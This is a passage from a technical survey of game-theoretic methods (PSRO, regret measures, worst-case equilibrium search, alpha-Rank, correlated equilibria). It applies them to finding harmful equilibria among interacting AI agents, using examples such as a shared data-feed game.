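The regret of the minimum-regret profile, by contrast, can never rise as strategies are added, because a larger set of strategies still contains every profile that the smaller one did. After strategy 2 is added, and again after strategy 3, the profile with the lowest regret in the base game is still for both players to use strategy 1, with a regret of 3. *R*(*X*) therefore goes 3, 3, 3, 0.

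Anytime PSRO, a 2022 variant for two-player zero-sum games, trains against the minimum-regret profile so that an analyst who stops at any time has a profile at least as good as the earlier ones. To find this profile, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a mixture of strategies to reduce its losses while a learner keeps training a best response to that mixture. A later version, self-play PSRO, also adds a strategy trained against the opponent's newest one, and Bighashdel and colleagues report that this improved performance.

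Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022) pointed out that *R*(*X*) never rises under any solver, so steady progress is no reason to prefer training against the minimum-regret profile. In their tests on games that were not zero-sum, doing so sometimes worked less well than using other solvers. They found the profile useful for comparing solvers, however. Earlier studies often judged a run with the Nash solver by the regret of the Nash equilibrium, and a run with the uniform solver by the regret of the uniform mixture. This confuses how good the strategies are with how they are mixed. In rock-paper-scissors, if one run has found Rock and Paper and another has found Rock and two copies of Paper, the Nash equilibrium of the first has a regret of 1 and the uniform mixture of the second has a regret of one third, although both runs have found the same two strategies. *R*(*X*) is one third for both.

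### What exact best responses guarantee

With the Nash solver, an exact oracle and exact payoffs, PSRO reaches a Nash equilibrium of any finite game. If a round finds a profitable deviation, that deviation must be a strategy missing from the table, and PSRO adds it. If there is none, PSRO has reached an equilibrium and stops. A finite game has only finitely many strategies to add, so the loop must eventually stop. This holds for any number of agents and any payoffs. Bighashdel and colleagues note that the oracle need not be exact, as long as it always has some chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists.

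The guarantee gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. A strategy specifies an action for every situation an agent can recognise, so an agent with 50 such situations and two actions in each has about 10¹⁵ unmixed strategies. Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that the double oracle method can need exponentially many rounds in games played over several moves, depending on how it breaks ties.

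Changing the solver can remove the guarantee. Rectified PSRO, proposed in 2019 for two-player zero-sum games, trains each strategy in the current equilibrium only against opponents that it beats or ties with, to build on its strengths. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) tested it on rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that wins 0.4 against each of the other three. Starting from Rock, the method adds Paper and then Scissors. Rock then trains against an equal mixture of Rock and Scissors, where Rock earns 0.5 and the fourth strategy earns 0.4. Paper and Scissors likewise earn more than the fourth strategy against their own training mixtures, so all three oracles return strategies already in the population and the search stops. Yet against an equal mixture of all three, the fourth strategy earns 0.4 and each of the others earns zero. The Nash solver would have trained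 against that mixture and found the fourth strategy.

McAleer and colleagues also showed how to train several strategies at once without losing the guarantee. Their method arranges the strategies in levels, and each one trains against the equilibrium of those below it. A strategy becomes permanent only when it has stopped improving and every strategy below it is already permanent. Until then, the higher levels get a head start by training against opponents that are still changing. The method beat all existing programs at Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and roughly 10⁵⁰ possible lines of play.

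### When training misses the profitable deviation

Reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best response in a large game. It may settle on a mediocre strategy or run out of training time before it finds a better one. The gain from switching to the strategy it finds is therefore only a lower bound on regret.

Write $s^*$ for agent *i*'s true best response to the target and $s'$ for the strategy that training produced. The agent's regret splits into two parts:

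$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \underbrace{u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)}_{\text{gain that training found}} + \underbrace{u_i(s^*, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(s', \sigma_{-i})}_{\text{shortfall of training}}$$

The analyst can estimate the first part as accurately as necessary by running more simulations. The second part is unknown, and more runs of the same strategies don't help to estimate it.

In the four-strategy game, a learner might find only the next strategy up. Its response to strategy 1 is then strategy 2, which gains 1, although the true regret is 3. Its response to strategy 2 is strategy 3, which also gains 1, although the true regret is now 4. If the learner never finds strategy 4, the loop stops with both players on strategy 3, where the measured regret is zero but the true regret is 5, the highest of the search.

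Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) call a profile that survives such a search a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues take this to mean "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". The result depends on the training budget as well as the game, so a claim that a harmful equilibrium exists should describe how hard the analyst tried to refute it.

A weak oracle can miss a strategy, which has the same effects as leaving it out by hand. A harmful profile may look stable when it isn't, or the analysis may never find a harmful equilibrium. More capable agents might find the missing strategy once deployed.

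Analysts can partly check the oracle by testing it on a problem with a known answer. They write a profitable deviation by hand, keep it out of training, and see whether the oracle finds a strategy that earns as much. The oracle may pass this test and still miss other deviations, but if it fails, a low measured regret is only weak evidence that no profitable deviation exists.

### Solvers that use only the current table

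All the solvers above except the minimum-regret profile compute their target from payoffs already in the table. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that every such solver has a bad case, even with an exact oracle. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any number *N*, there is a two-player zero-sum game with *N* strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or does so only after adding every strategy.

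The proof constructs the game one strategy at a time. The solver chooses each target using only the payoffs so far, so the game's designer can work out the next target before defining the next strategy. The designer makes the new strategy a best response to that target, but not to any earlier target, and makes it beat every existing strategy. The last strategy added therefore beats all the others, so it is the equilibrium, and the search reaches it last. If the oracle instead starts returning only strategies that are already in the table, the search stalls and never reaches an equilibrium.

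Zhang and colleagues show that some of these bad cases have an equilibrium that uses only *S* strategies, and that a solver tailored to the game could reach it within *S* + 2 rounds. If a game has 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses one of them, the tailored solver would need at most 3 rounds instead of at least 99. But it needs payoffs from the whole game, so it is no use in practice.

Global PSRO, a practical remedy, tries several possible additions before choosing one. In each round, it takes one target from an ordinary solver and draws others at random from all possible mixtures of the existing strategies. It trains a response to each target with a single neural network that takes the target as an input, because training a separate network for each would take too much computation. For each response, it then estimates what *R*(*X*) would be if that response were added to the table,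 and adds the one that gives the lowest value. Estimating *R*(*X*) also produces a best response to the improved set of strategies, so the method adds that too.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. After 153.6 million steps of simulated play, the estimated *R*(*X*) was 0.046 for Global PSRO, 0.193 for the Nash solver, 0.191 for anytime PSRO and 0.366 for projected replicator dynamics. The best of the other methods, which also shares one network among its strategies, reached 0.132. The step count includes the training used to choose between candidates, so Global PSRO's advantage did not come from extra simulation. Choosing a candidate at random removed much of the benefit. On Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, the Nash solver did slightly better, presumably because a few strategies already cover most of the game.

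These figures are estimates from a trained opponent, averaged over four runs. Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps. The true value can't rise when strategies are only added, so at least one estimate must be inaccurate. The gap between 0.046 and 0.193 is much larger than that rise, but a difference of 0.03 between two methods would be little evidence that one is better.

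### What carries over to harmful equilibria

Much of this work concerns two-player zero-sum games, where the players' interests are directly opposed. These players cannot profit together at someone else's expense, the way petrol stations can when they all raise prices. Most harmful equilibria of interest for AI safety therefore occur in other games.

The basic convergence argument holds for all finite games, and *R*(*X*) never rises in any of them. The bad case that Zhang and colleagues constructed also remains a problem, since a solver meant for all games must handle zero-sum ones too. Their remedy is harder to extend. Anytime PSRO and Global PSRO both rely on the fact that, in two-player zero-sum games, the mixture with the lowest regret is the one that loses least to its strongest opponent. Zhang and colleagues leave other games to future work because *R*(*X*) is harder to compute there.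 Solving the table is also harder, since computers can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game quickly, but no known method is fast for all games.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, so finding one is enough to know the game's value, though harm to outsiders could still differ between equilibria. In the ten-agent data-feed game, both the agents' payoffs and the harm depend on which equilibrium they reach. PSRO is guaranteed to reach only one equilibrium, and the starting strategies may determine which one.

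Suppose all ten agents start with the random policy, which uses the feed half the time. An agent that always uses the feed then expects 1 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.8, less than the 3 it would get from an independent source. The oracle returns the independent strategy, the next solution has all ten agents independent, and the search stops with no harm. If the benefit from each other user of the feed rises from 0.4 to 0.5, always using the feed yields an expected 3.25 against random opponents. The oracle then returns the feed strategy, and the search stops with all ten agents on the feed and a harm of 100. Both outcomes are true equilibria in both versions of the game, but PSRO finds only one of them in each version, even with an exact oracle.

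Bighashdel and colleagues acknowledge that PSRO research mostly aims to find a single equilibrium. They suggest finding every equilibrium of the current table and training against each, which takes more computation per round. This would help once the table contains both data sources. If agents could also check the feed against a second source, training against the equilibrium where all agents use the shared feed could find that strategy, while training against the one where all use independent sources probably would not. But after the first round of the original game, the table contains only the random policy and the independent strategy, and its only equilibrium is harmless. An analyst could restart from different strategies or change the oracle's training objective to target harm directly. Among other variants, joint PSRO uses correlated equilibrium as its solution concept, and mean-field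 PSRO adapts the loop to very large populations.

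## Searching for the worst equilibrium

PSRO stops at the first equilibrium it reaches, which may not be the one a safety analyst most needs to know about. Suppose the analyst starts the ten-agent data-feed game with only the independent source in the table. No agent gains by being the only one to switch to the shared feed, so an exact oracle returns the independent source again. The search stops after one round with zero regret and zero harm, and both figures are correct. But no simulation included the shared feed, so the analyst has no record of the equilibrium with a harm of 100.

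The starting strategies and the tie-breaking rule almost completely determine which equilibrium the double oracle method finds, as Wang and Wellman (2024) point out in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. In their small version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each pick a number from 1 to 5. If both pick 5, each gets 6, but a player that picks 4 against 5 gets 7 and leaves the other with 3. The players keep undercutting each other until both pick 1 and get 2 each, and the double oracle method always ends there. Yet when both pick 5, the regret is only 1 and the payoffs are three times as high. If those payoffs came at customers' expense, the analyst would want to know about that profile too.

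### Defining the worst equilibrium

The price of anarchy, which goes back to work by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999, depends on the equilibrium with the lowest welfare. If W(σ) is the welfare of a profile, usually the total payoff, and $E_0$ is the set of equilibria, then

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\max_{\sigma} W(\sigma)}{\min_{\sigma \in E_0} W(\sigma)}$$

In the data-feed game, the harmless all-independent equilibrium and the mixed one tie for the lowest welfare. A safety search needs the same kind of extreme value, but for harm. Write $H^*(r)$ for the highest harm of any profile with regret of at most *r*:

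$$H^*(r) = \max_{\sigma:\, \epsilon(\sigma) \le r} H(\sigma)$$

The worst-equilibrium harm is then $H^*(0)$, which is 100 in the data-feed game. Dividing this by the lowest achievable harm, as the price of anarchy does with welfare, is impossible in this game because the lowest harm is zero.

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note that a single equilibrium isn't enough to estimate the price of anarchy. The same is true of $H^*(0)$, because each equilibrium the analyst finds gives only a lower bound, and finding the exact value requires searching all of them.

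### How hard the search is

Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with at least a given welfare. This means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those. A method for this problem is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table.

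Conitzer and Sandholm (2008), in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved a stronger result by turning logic puzzles into games. Each puzzle has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". A solution must satisfy every clause. In the game, both players have the same strategies: one for each variable, one for each setting of a variable, one for each clause, and a safe option called *f*.

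If the puzzle has a solution, there is an equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly over the *n* settings in that solution and earn *n* − 1 each. If the settings violate a clause, a player can switch to that clause's strategy and earn *n*, so randomising over them is not an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium is for both players to choose *f* and earn a tiny amount. An analyst who could quickly tell whether the game has an equilibrium with high welfare could quickly solve any such puzzle. Since the welfare of the *f* equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to zero, even approximating the best welfare is just as hard.

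The same construction works for harm. Let the harm be 1 when neither player uses *f*, and 0 otherwise. The game then has a harmful equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The harmless equilibrium is easy to find. Any other strategy earns nothing against *f*, so PSRO started from *f* would stop immediately.

Conitzer and Sandholm's result concerns exact equilibria. Accepting approximate ones makes the problem somewhat easier, because an algorithm for two-player games solves it in time that grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size but much more slowly than exponentially. However, *How hard is it to approximate the best nash equilibrium?* gives evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with high welfare. The worst correlated equilibrium, which the next section covers, is easier to compute and at least as harmful as the worst Nash equilibrium.

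These results describe how the work grows in the worst case, and small tables are still manageable. In a two-player game, the analyst can guess which strategies each player uses with positive probability and then solve a set of linear equations and inequalities. Conitzer and Sandholm say that algorithms of this kind are often quite fast in practice, but the algorithms stop at the first equilibrium they find. To find the worst one, the analyst has to try every guess. There are 961 guesses if each player has five strategies, about a million with ten and about a trillion with twenty.

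With more than two agents, the equations are generally no longer linear. If the agents are interchangeable and all use the same mixture, a game with five strategies requires only 31 guesses about which strategies the mixture includes. The data-feed game requires three (only the feed, only the independent source, or both), and each leads to one of the game's three equilibria.

The problem can be hard even with only two strategies if it matters which agents use them. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) considers players on a social network who each choose between two actions. Finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare is NP-hard both when players want to match their neighbours and when they want to differ from them. If the agents in the data-feed game benefited only from sharing the feed with particular partners, the table would need 1,024 rows instead of eleven.

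Agents can reach a harmful equilibrium even when it is too hard for the analyst to find. The analyst has to search the whole game, while the agents only have to arrive at one outcome. If seven of the ten agents happen to be using the feed, each of the others gains by joining, and they reach the harmful equilibrium without any search. Conitzer and Sandholm do conclude, however, that players can't always be expected to play an equilibrium in sufficiently large games.

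### Why an accurate table can give the wrong answer

An analyst who finds every equilibrium of the estimated payoff table may still get the worst-equilibrium harm badly wrong. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that small changes in payoffs can add or remove equilibria. When the most harmful equilibrium appears or disappears this way, the worst-equilibrium harm changes abruptly.

In the three-bidder auction, payoff errors of 0.05 are enough to create a second equilibrium, in which all three bidders bid 0.5. The seller's highest equilibrium revenue then rises from about 66 to about 110. More simulation helps in this game, but no fixed level of accuracy is enough for every game, because the deviation gain that rules out a harmful profile can be arbitrarily small.

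Cousins and colleagues proved that the best and worst values over *all* profiles are much less sensitive to payoff errors than those over equilibria. If no payoff is off by more than ε, the estimated lowest average payoff over all profiles is also off by at most ε, because each profile's value moves by at most ε and the set of profiles stays the same. Payoff errors can, however, change which profiles are equilibria.

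Similarly, if every harm average is accurate to within η, so is the highest harm over all profiles. If this highest harm is more than η below the threshold, no equilibrium among the included strategies can be harmful, and the analyst doesn't need to solve the game. This is a useful first check, but it often overstates the risk because the most harmful profile may not be an equilibrium. In the auction, revenue is highest, at about 154, when all three bidders bid 0.7, yet each could gain at least 6 by bidding less.

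### A bound that misses no equilibrium

A better bound comes from the containment result, by which every true equilibrium has regret of at most 2ε in the estimated table. Let $\hat H^*(r)$ be the highest estimated harm among profiles with estimated regret of at most *r*. If payoffs are accurate to within ε and harm to within η, then

$$H^*(0) \;\le\; \hat H^*(2\epsilon) + \eta \;\le\; H^*(4\epsilon) + 2\eta$$

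The first inequality holds because the most harmful true equilibrium is among the profiles that $\hat H^*(2\epsilon)$ covers. The second holds because the profile with the highest estimated harm among these has true regret of at most 4ε and true harm at most η below its estimate.

The analyst therefore gets an upper bound on the harm of every equilibrium among the included strategies. This bound can cause false alarms, since it may come from a profile that isn't an equilibrium. To also cover profiles with a true regret of up to *r*, the analyst can replace 0, 2ε and 4ε with *r*, *r* + 2ε and *r* + 4ε.

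Suppose that in the data-feed game each other user of the feed adds only 0.2 to an agent's payoff. When all ten share the feed, each earns 2.8 and could earn 3 by leaving, so the only equilibrium is all-independent and the worst-equilibrium harm is zero. If payoffs are accurate only to within 0.1, the analyst has to consider every profile with an estimated regret of up to 0.2. These may well include all-shared, which would make the bound on harm 100. Reducing the error to 0.04 takes about six times as many runs but is certain to rule out all-shared, because that profile's true regret of 0.2 exceeds the new 4ε of 0.16.

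Such a false alarm can still be useful, because an operator earning 2.8 might not bother to switch for an extra 0.2, especially if switching costs something. The harm would continue as long as nobody switched.

The bound fails if the search misses the most harmful profile, which may be mixed. If the agents are interchangeable and all use the same mixture, the analyst can try a grid of mixtures. With probabilities in steps of 0.05, the grid has 10,626 points for five strategies and about 10 million for ten. The analyst should allow a little extra regret to cover mixtures between grid points. Profiles in which the agents use different mixtures need a separate search.

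### Starting from many places

When the table is too large to search exhaustively, analysts commonly run replicator dynamics from many starting points. For interchangeable agents, Wellman and colleagues give the update from one step to the next as

$$\sigma_{t+1}(s) = \sigma_t(s)\Big[1 + \beta\Big(U_s(\sigma_t) - \sum_{s'} \sigma_t(s')\,U_{s'}(\sigma_t)\Big)\Big]$$

where $U_s(\sigma_t)$ is the expected payoff of strategy *s* when every other agent uses the mixture $\sigma_t$, and β sets the step size.

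In the data-feed game, if *p* is the probability of using the feed, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1} = p_t\big[1 + \beta(1 - p_t)(3.6\,p_t - 2)\big]$$

The probability *p* rises when it is above 5/9 and falls when it is below. With β = 0.5, a run that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.619 and continues towards all-shared, while a run that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.475 and continues towards all-independent. An analyst who ran the method once, from the usual even mixture, would find only the harmless equilibrium. With ten starting values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance of missing the harmful one is about 0.3%.

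Random starts are more likely to miss the harmful equilibrium when few starting points lead to it. If only 1% do, a hundred random starts will all miss it 37% of the time. The method may also cycle without settling, and it won't normally settle on an unstable equilibrium such as the mixed one here. Wellman and colleagues advise keeping a backup algorithm, and cite a recommendation to also run gradient descent from varied starting points.

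Replicator dynamics can't add a strategy that is missing from the table, but the analyst can look for one by restarting PSRO with different initial strategies. If PSRO starts with only the shared feed, it stops at once with all ten agents on the feed, a regret of zero and a harm of 100. But this start requires someone to have already thought of the feed. Restarting from freshly initialised neural networks may not add much variety, since untrained networks may all act more or less at random. In this game, starting from random play always leads to the harmless equilibrium.

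### Training responses to look for harm

Another way to steer PSRO is to change what the oracle maximises. Wang and Wellman compared five objectives for two-player games. In the table, $u_i$ is the payoff of the agent in training, $u_j$ is the other player's payoff, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1.

| Objective | What the new strategy maximises |
|---|---|
| Own payoff (standard PSRO) | $u_i$ |
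| Nash product | $w\,u_i + (1-w)\,u_i u_j$ |
| Social welfare | $w\,u_i + (1-w)\,u_j$ |
| Social equity | $w\,u_i - (1-w)\,\lvert u_i - u_j \rvert$ |
| Minimising the opponent's payoff | $w\,u_i - (1-w)\,u_j$ |

Wang and Wellman's main test was a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide several types of item. Each player knows only its own value for each item, agreements lose value with delay, and each player gets a fallback payoff if they reach no deal. Such games often have many equilibria. They combined five meta-strategy solvers with the first three objectives and averaged the results over 15 random seeds. To compare the final tables fairly, they applied the same solution concepts to each, including Nash equilibrium and a uniform mixture of the strategies.

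With the Nash solver, both the Nash-product and social-welfare objectives led to equilibria with significantly higher total payoffs than the standard objective, and the Nash product did best on all five measures. The improvement held for the other solvers too. The social-welfare objective worked best with a weight of 0.8 on the agent's own payoff and 0.2 on the other player's, although equal weights of 0.5 would have matched total welfare exactly. As intended, the social-equity objective narrowed the gap between the players' equilibrium payoffs, and minimising the opponent's payoff widened it. Wang and Wellman report similar effects in large attack-graph games, which model attacks on computer networks.

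Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, steer PSRO differently. In each round they build an exploration policy that imitates behaviour with high welfare, and use it to skew the search towards better equilibria. Both papers measure success by the players' payoffs. A safety analyst could use the same idea with harm to outsiders, by training an extra response that maximises

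$$u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) + \lambda\, H(s', \sigma_{-i})$$

where λ is a bonus for each unit of harm.

In the data-feed game, when all ten agents are independent, an agent that moves to the feed earns 1 and causes a harm of 1, so its score is 1 + λ. Staying independent scores 3. If the bonus λ is above 2 per unit of harm, the oracle returns the feed and PSRO adds it to the table. The analyst then drops the bonus and solves the table using the agents' true payoffs, which gives all three equilibria. The solver has to look for more than one equilibrium, because a solver that returns only the all-independent equilibrium would miss the harmful one.

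The search must judge stability on true payoffs because the bonus can make almost any harmful profile look stable. In the version where each other user adds only 0.2, an agent that leaves the all-shared profile gains 0.2 in true payoff but reduces the harm by 19, from 100 to 81. A bonus of just over 0.01 per unit of harm is therefore enough to make the profile look stable. PSRO should therefore keep training ordinary responses alongside the harm-seeking ones and use only the ordinary responses to estimate regret. This roughly doubles the training in each round.

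The right bonus depends on the units of harm and on what the other agents are doing. Wang and Wellman's best weight of 0.8 corresponds to a bonus of 0.25, which would be far too small to bring in the feed if all agents started out independent. But if four other agents already used the feed, a fifth would lose only 0.4 by joining and would add 9 units of harm, so a bonus of 0.05 would be enough.

The method fails when no single agent can cause harm. Suppose the feed did no damage until at least five agents used it. If one agent moved to the feed while the rest stayed independent, it would earn less and cause no harm, so the oracle would not select that move, however large the bonus. The analyst could instead train all ten agents together to maximise harm, add the resulting strategies to the table, and check whether any harmful combination of them is an equilibrium under the true payoffs.

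### Which equilibrium the agents would reach

An analyst who has found several equilibria will want to know which one the agents are likely to reach. One measure is the size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction, the share of starting mixtures from which a learning process leads to it. Under replicator dynamics, all-shared has a basin of 4/9 (44%) and all-independent has the other 56%. Replicator dynamics is a reasonable first guess at how learning agents behave because work cited by Wellman and colleagues formally links it to several standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

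Treating 44% as a probability assumes that every starting mixture is equally likely, and the probability this gives depends on how the analyst listed the strategies. If the table contains two identical independent sources, a random mixture of the three strategies puts more than 5/9 of its weight on the feed only 20% of the time. The basin of the harmful equilibrium has shrunk by more than half, although the situation is the same. PSRO can easily cause this problem because it often adds near-copies of existing strategies.

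Alpha-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids choosing a starting point by asking where the agents would spend their time in the long run. It imagines a population of *m* individuals behind each agent, all using the same strategy. Occasionally an individual switches at random, and the new strategy either takes over its population or dies out before anything else changes. If the switch changes the payoff by Δ, the probability that it takes over is

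$$\rho(\Delta) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \Delta}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m \Delta}}$$

where α controls how strongly selection favours higher payoffs. When α is large, improvements usually spread and costly switches almost never do. These probabilities define a random walk over the unmixed profiles. The analyst computes the share of time that the walk spends at each profile and repeats the calculation for different values of α until the ranking settles. The answer is unique for each α, even when the game has many equilibria.

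For the data-feed game, this calculation strongly favours the harmless equilibrium. To get from all-independent to all-shared, five agents in turn have to accept losses of 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 6. In the other direction, the losses are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 4. It is therefore easier to leave the harmful equilibrium than to enter it, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives

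$$\frac{\text{time at all-shared}}{\text{time at all-independent}} = e^{-2\alpha(m-1)}$$

This is close to zero when α is large. But if the benefit from each other user rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the losses become 5 for entering the harmful equilibrium and 7.5 for leaving it. The exponent changes to +2.5α(*m* − 1), and the process spends nearly all its time in the harmful equilibrium, even though the basin of all-shared grows only from 44% to 56%.

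Alpha-Rank weights an equilibrium by how much time the agents spend there in the long run, which may be far longer than any deployment. Agents take longer to leave an equilibrium when selection is stronger, so agents that start on the shared feed could stay there for years even if alpha-Rank gives that equilibrium almost no weight. Alpha-Rank also assumes that agents switch one at a time and by chance, but one vendor could put seven agents on the feed through a default setting, and the other three would then gain by joining. Both measures can help an analyst decide which harmful equilibria to examine first, but a low score on either is a poor reason to dismiss an equilibrium, especially when the analyst knows how the agents will be configured at launch.

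## Coordinated behaviour: shared signals, coalitions and repeated play

Regret doesn't account for several agents changing strategy at once, as when a vendor changes a default, and Nash equilibrium doesn't account for agents that act on a common signal. Agents that meet repeatedly can also sustain a harmful pattern by threatening to punish any agent that deviates, but an analyst will see this only if the simulated strategies can depend on past play.

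### Acting on a shared signal

*Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) illustrates shared signals with the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards a junction. If both stop, each gets 4. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither stops, both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, each driver stops half the time, so they crash a quarter of the time and each gets 2.5 on average. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go raises each driver's average to 3, and neither has a reason to disobey it.

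The traffic light is a correlated equilibrium. A common source draws a profile from a known distribution μ and tells each agent only its own part. Write μ(*s*, *t*) for the probability that agent *i* is told to play *s* while the others are told to play the combination *t*. Then μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent *i*, every recommendation *s* and every alternative *s′*,

$$\sum_{t} \mu(s,t)\,\big[u_i(s',t) - u_i(s,t)\big] \le 0$$

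In a correlated equilibrium, an agent told to play *s* expects no gain from playing *s′* instead, given what it can infer from its recommendation about what the others were told to play. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so an agent's own recommendation gives it no information about the others'.

Suppose that whenever both drivers stop, traffic backs up and causes outsiders a harm of 1. The expected harm is 1/4 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and zero in the two pure ones. Now let the signal choose each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver told to stop knows that the other is equally likely to stop or go, so its expected payoff is 2.5 whether it stops or goes, and it gains nothing by disobeying. This correlated equilibrium has an expected harm of 1/3, which is higher than in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

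A coarse correlated equilibrium is less demanding. Each agent decides whether to follow the signal before receiving its recommendation, so the gains from switching to *s′* are summed over all recommendations:

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{t} \mu(s,t)\,\big[u_i(s',t) - u_i(s,t)\big] \le 0$$

Adding up the inequalities for a correlated equilibrium gives those for a coarse correlated equilibrium, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. If each agent has only two strategies, the two definitions are equivalent.

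With more strategies, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can differ a great deal. In the five-number Traveler's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to pick 1, because of undercutting. Suppose the players share a signal that is "5" with probability 2/3 and "1" otherwise, and both pick the number signalled. Each then expects 4.67. A player that ignored the signal and always picked 4 would get 7 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 4.67, and every other fixed number earns no more. The signal is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although a player that had already seen "5" would do better to pick 4.

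Agents' play can become correlated even if nobody builds a signalling device. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011) explain in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* that if agents play repeatedly and each learns to do at least as well on average as its best fixed strategy would have done, the frequencies of their joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. They approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria if each agent also could not have gained by replacing one strategy with another wherever it used the first. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) note in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that the weaker kind of learning can still permit collusion, and cite work that uses the stronger kind to limit inflated prices. Similarly, in the Traveler's Dilemma, only the weaker standard allows both players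 to keep picking 5.

### Computing the most harmful correlated equilibrium

Finding the most harmful Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, but the most harmful correlated equilibrium of a full table is the solution to a linear program:

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{s,t} \mu(s,t)\,H(s,t)$$

subject to the correlated-equilibrium inequalities, with probabilities that are non-negative and add up to 1. The table supplies the payoffs and harm averages, so the only unknowns are the probabilities, and they enter every expression linearly. Standard software solves such problems in time polynomial in the size of the table. Jiang and Leyton-Brown write out the version that maximises total payoff, and putting harm in its place changes only the objective.

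Since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, the answer is also an upper bound on the harm in the worst Nash equilibrium. If it is below the threshold τ, no Nash or correlated equilibrium among the included strategies is harmful. If it is above τ, the analyst has found a harmful correlated equilibrium, though there may be no harmful Nash equilibrium. In chicken, a threshold of 0.3 would produce this result.

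The program can also allow for sampling error. If payoffs are accurate to within ε, subtracting 2ε from each bracketed gain keeps every true correlated equilibrium within the constraints. Adding η, the error in the harm averages, to the result then gives a valid upper bound.

The drawback is the size of the table. Ten agents with five strategies each have about 9.8 million profiles, and the program has a probability for each one, although it has only 200 inequalities (50 for the coarse version). If the agents are interchangeable and harm depends only on how many use each strategy, the program shrinks to 1,001 probabilities and 20 inequalities. This doesn't change which levels of harm are possible in equilibrium, because averaging an equilibrium over all reorderings of the agents gives another equilibrium with the same harm.

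Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that symmetry makes this kind of problem tractable in general. When payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each strategy, an algorithm can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in time polynomial in the size of the compact table. They also listed eight classes of compactly described games in which the same problem is NP-hard, including congestion games and games on networks where each agent has few neighbours. Most of the proofs turn a logic or covering puzzle into a game that has an outcome giving every agent its maximum possible payoff exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No agent could improve on such an outcome, so it is an equilibrium, and anyone who could find the best equilibrium could solve the puzzle. If harm is money that the agents take from customers, it rises with their total payoff, so finding the most harmful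 equilibrium is also NP-hard in these classes.

Settling for an approximation doesn't help in general. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that in compactly described games of many players, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium with higher total payoff than the worst one. If harm rises with total payoff, an analyst could quickly find some equilibrium but could not, in general, tell whether a more harmful one existed. The paper also gives an efficient approximation method for games in which each agent's payoff depends on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as Cournot competition, where the price depends on total output.

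The analysis so far covers only strategies that the analyst has already listed. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when each agent's strategies form a continuous space of many dimensions, as a neural network's weights do, computing even an approximate correlated equilibrium can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. The linear program is therefore suited to a finite table of strategies, which another method has to supply.

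### Joint PSRO

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) adapted PSRO to this purpose in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*. In joint PSRO, the meta-strategy solver returns a single distribution over profiles instead of a separate mixture for each agent. Each agent receives one recommendation, a whole policy, before play begins.

The oracle has two versions. In the coarse version, each agent trains one new strategy per round against the others' recommended strategies, which are drawn jointly to preserve any correlation among them. In the other version, an agent trains a separate response to each recommendation it might receive, against the strategies the others are likely to play when it receives that recommendation. An agent with six possible recommendations therefore needs six training runs per round instead of one.

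Both versions converge if the game is finite, the solver always returns an equilibrium of the table, and the responses are exact. The coarse version converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game, and the other version converges to a correlated equilibrium. The proof follows the one for ordinary PSRO. In the worst case, convergence takes exponentially many rounds.

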